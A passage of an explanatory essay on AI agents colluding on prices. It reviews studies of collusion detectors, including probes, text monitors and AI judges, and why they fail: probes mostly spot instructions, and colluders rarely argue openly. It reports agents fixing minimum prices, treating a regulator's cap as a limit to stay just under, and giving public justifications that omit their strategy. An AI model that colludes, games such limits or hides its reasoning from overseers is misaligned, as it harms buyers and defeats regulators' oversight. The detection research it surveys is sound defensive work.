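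These figures are impressive, but they come from 40 runs per model and are for whichever rule performed best. No single rule was best on every task, so a firm would have to pick one without knowing which would work. When Rose and colleagues tried their detectors on experiments in which agents had colluded without being instructed to, the results only partly carried over.

### Telling an instruction from a decision

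Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason. Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman reused the committee scenarios with another open model, Qwen3-14B, and added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

A probe of the NARCBench type did no better than chance at distinguishing agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a second published type of detector, which flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. On a trading floor, detectors like these would have been about as likely to flag the four traders who turned down wash trades as the RBS trader who took part.

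Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, whose honest examples included refusers. It separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, in repeats with a code-review task and two other models. Some of the drop may be because the probe wasn't trained on text without the instructions. Still, the instructions seem to account for most of the probe's success.

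Scoring a committee after it has voted, as NARCBench does in its main task, can also make detectors look better than they are. At that point, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99. The same rule detects nothing before the vote, when a warning would be more useful.

Second, a probe can outperform a text monitor without having found hidden intentions. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so the text monitor had little to find. The best tool Mohsin and Rahman could build for reading public positions caught only 5 per cent of attempts.

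To look for the decision itself, they gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices can't succeed by spotting the instructions, because the refusers had them too. These are the shares of collusion attempts that each detector caught before the vote, with its threshold set so that 1 per cent of honest groups raised a false alarm:

| Detector | Attempts caught |
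|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Text classifier that counts words | 20% |
| Best AI judge reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

The last probe is the most sensitive, but it mostly detects who received the instructions. The probe trained on free choices comes closer to detecting a decision but misses more than half of the attempts. If 20 of 1,000 groups were colluding, it would catch nine and flag about ten honest ones. Training it on more examples did not help.

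A probe that detects instructions can still help a firm whose agent has received instructions the firm doesn't know about. It may also detect a goal that came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents without instructing them to collude. The probe trained with refusers ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but with its old threshold it also flagged between 21 and 28 per cent of honest runs. The other probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding runs. Each new setting therefore needs a new threshold, which an operator can set using honest runs.

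Neither team has shown that probes reliably detect collusion that arises unprompted. On one set of such episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a program that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In the experiment with 229 episodes, by contrast, the agents put their collusion into words in only 2. The vending machine agents emailed one another about minimum prices, so a message search would probably have caught them. Lee's pricing agents could not communicate, so there would have been no messages to search.

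An outside investigator also needs access to the activations. For a closed model, that means asking the developer.

### Intervening before a price takes effect

An operator can reject a price without waiting for proof of collusion. Anto and Vazquez tested this in *Oversight is Not Compliance* with pairs of agents that repeatedly set prices under a simulated regulator. The regulator either logged the agents' prices, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price.

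The best intervention depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini charged more than the competitive price under every intervention, and its notes suggest that it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just under. UBS's ten-basis-point limit for LIBOR submissions similarly left room for misconduct within the limit.

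The agents also left three records for the regulator to read: private notes, a public justification for each price, and a form disclosing their strategy. The form was the clearest, but none reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. Sometimes the public justification left out strategy described in the notes, and sometimes the notes were unclear too.

The law firm Bristows advises businesses to set clear limits for their agents, monitor them and intervene quickly. The CMA suggests testing how an agent responds to different wordings of its instructions, and adding an explicit ban on collusion. This advice is reasonable, but when a firm changes models, it can't assume that its safeguards will still work. A ban in the prompt stopped collusion in one of the earlier pricing experiments but not in another.

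### Who would confess?

Leniency worked on the banks because each feared that another would report first. An AI agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison, so leniency has to appeal to the firm that uses the agent. In Britain a firm can be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or criminal conviction. The Competition and Markets Authority now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also pays up to 250,000 pounds to people who report illegal cartels, including those that use algorithms.

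A firm can confess only to misconduct it knows about. Trader A knew what he was asking for, and his requests were in UBS's records when the bank searched for evidence. A retailer might never read its agent's messages, and would have a reason not to if it thought ignorance would protect it. The CMA discourages firms from staying ignorant by warning that a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect its pricing tool to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody told it that the tool did.

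Some agents might report collusion to the firm themselves. In Ozer and colleagues' programming experiment, Claude agents usually told the user about a teammate's cheating, though other models rarely did. Nobody knows whether Claude agents would report price fixing as readily, particularly when it benefits the user.

If it isn't an offence for agents to merely learn not to undercut one another, leniency does not help expose them, because there is nothing to confess and no fine to avoid.

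### When high prices are not an agreement

Competition law in Britain and the EU prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing without going as far as an agreement. The CMA borrows four scenarios from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke, which show where this leaves pricing software:

| Scenario | Legal position in Britain |
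|---|---|
| Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Clearly illegal |
| Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared tool | Can be illegal even if the rivals never communicate directly |
| Each firm's software reacts predictably to the others' prices | Illegal only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
| Agents told to maximise profit learn to coordinate | The same test applies, but no person may have intended it |

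The first scenario has already led to a case, in which the CMA found in 2016 that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

Agents that promise one another a minimum price come close to an ordinary cartel. Their owners could argue that they themselves never agreed to anything, but the banks could be liable without their managers approving each chat. The General Court even counted conversations in which Credit Suisse's dealer had only been able to read what others wrote. A firm might therefore be liable if its agent only received a rival's plans, though no court in these cases had to decide whether an AI agent's messages count as the firm's own.

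Agents that keep prices high by watching one another are harder to expose. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so two agents that learned to keep prices high by watching each other's prices could meet their definition of collusion. Two petrol stations that did the same would probably not be breaking the law. A detector could therefore apply this definition correctly and still flag legal conduct.

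Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination there without proving that the firms intended it or had any understanding with each other. It still needs evidence that competition is working badly.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered the same problem in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), which reported companies' concern that agents could coordinate tacitly if sellers relied on only a few of them. That condition is plausible, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026. However, in Lee's experiment, mixing models did not reliably lower prices.

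The French authority concluded that agents did not yet negotiate or buy independently enough to form cartels of this kind. It recommended enforcing existing rules fully and trying guidelines before new laws. Its opinion studied the sector and did not rule on any company's conduct.

### Who answers for an agent?

Firms other than the one deploying the technology can also be punished. The CMA warns that a pricing adviser can be liable, for example if it uses confidential information from several rivals to recommend prices to each of them. This is so even though regulators have stressed that the business deploying the technology, rather than its provider, is responsible for complying with the law, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

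On 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar. CoStar is also under investigation (TLT, *CMA focus on AI and competition law*). The law firm Paul, Weiss calls the case the authority's first substantial enforcement action over information sharing through an algorithm. The CMA has announced only a suspicion, and the case concerns a shared data service, not agents that reached an agreement by themselves.

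American authorities have also focused on shared tools. In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court that hotels could not use algorithms to evade antitrust law. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes the Department of Justice's allegation that RealPage's software let landlords share rent data and align their prices. Stephenson Harwood reports several EU investigations into algorithmic pricing but no infringement decisions yet.

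These tools are more like the broker Lord Libor than Trader A because, like the broker, they give rivals a common source of information. The ICAP judgment suggests that a provider's liability may depend on whether it could have foreseen that rivals were involved. A company that sells one pricing agent to every hotel in a city could clearly foresee that rivals would use it, though an authority would still have to show that the rivals were coordinating. The developer of a general model with millions of users would usually know much less about any particular market.

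An agent's instructions may show what its owner intended, and Jain and Kiran argue that firms should disclose them. In their simulation, two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. When told to be efficient, the agents split the market after two rounds, with each dominating one product. When told to dominate the competition, they took five rounds to specialise even partly. The article mentions no repeats, and a single ten-round run under each instruction would be weak evidence about the effect of wording. Still, the results illustrate why a harmless-looking prompt can't clear a firm of collusion, and why aggressive language in a prompt isn't necessarily evidence of a cartel.

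Fraud is harder to prove than a breach of competition law, because prosecutors have to show what somebody believed or intended. The Hayes case depended on whether submitters believed their figures. If an agent had chosen the figure, it would be unclear whose belief mattered. A prosecutor can't charge a language model, and the employee who set it up might have had no opinion about that day's rate. The 2012 offence of making misleading statements about a benchmark also covers recklessness, so it might apply to an employee who ignored signs that the agent's figures were false. The agent's log could show that it submitted a lower figure than it had estimated, but the prosecutor would still need evidence that a person had seen the log or had chosen not to look.
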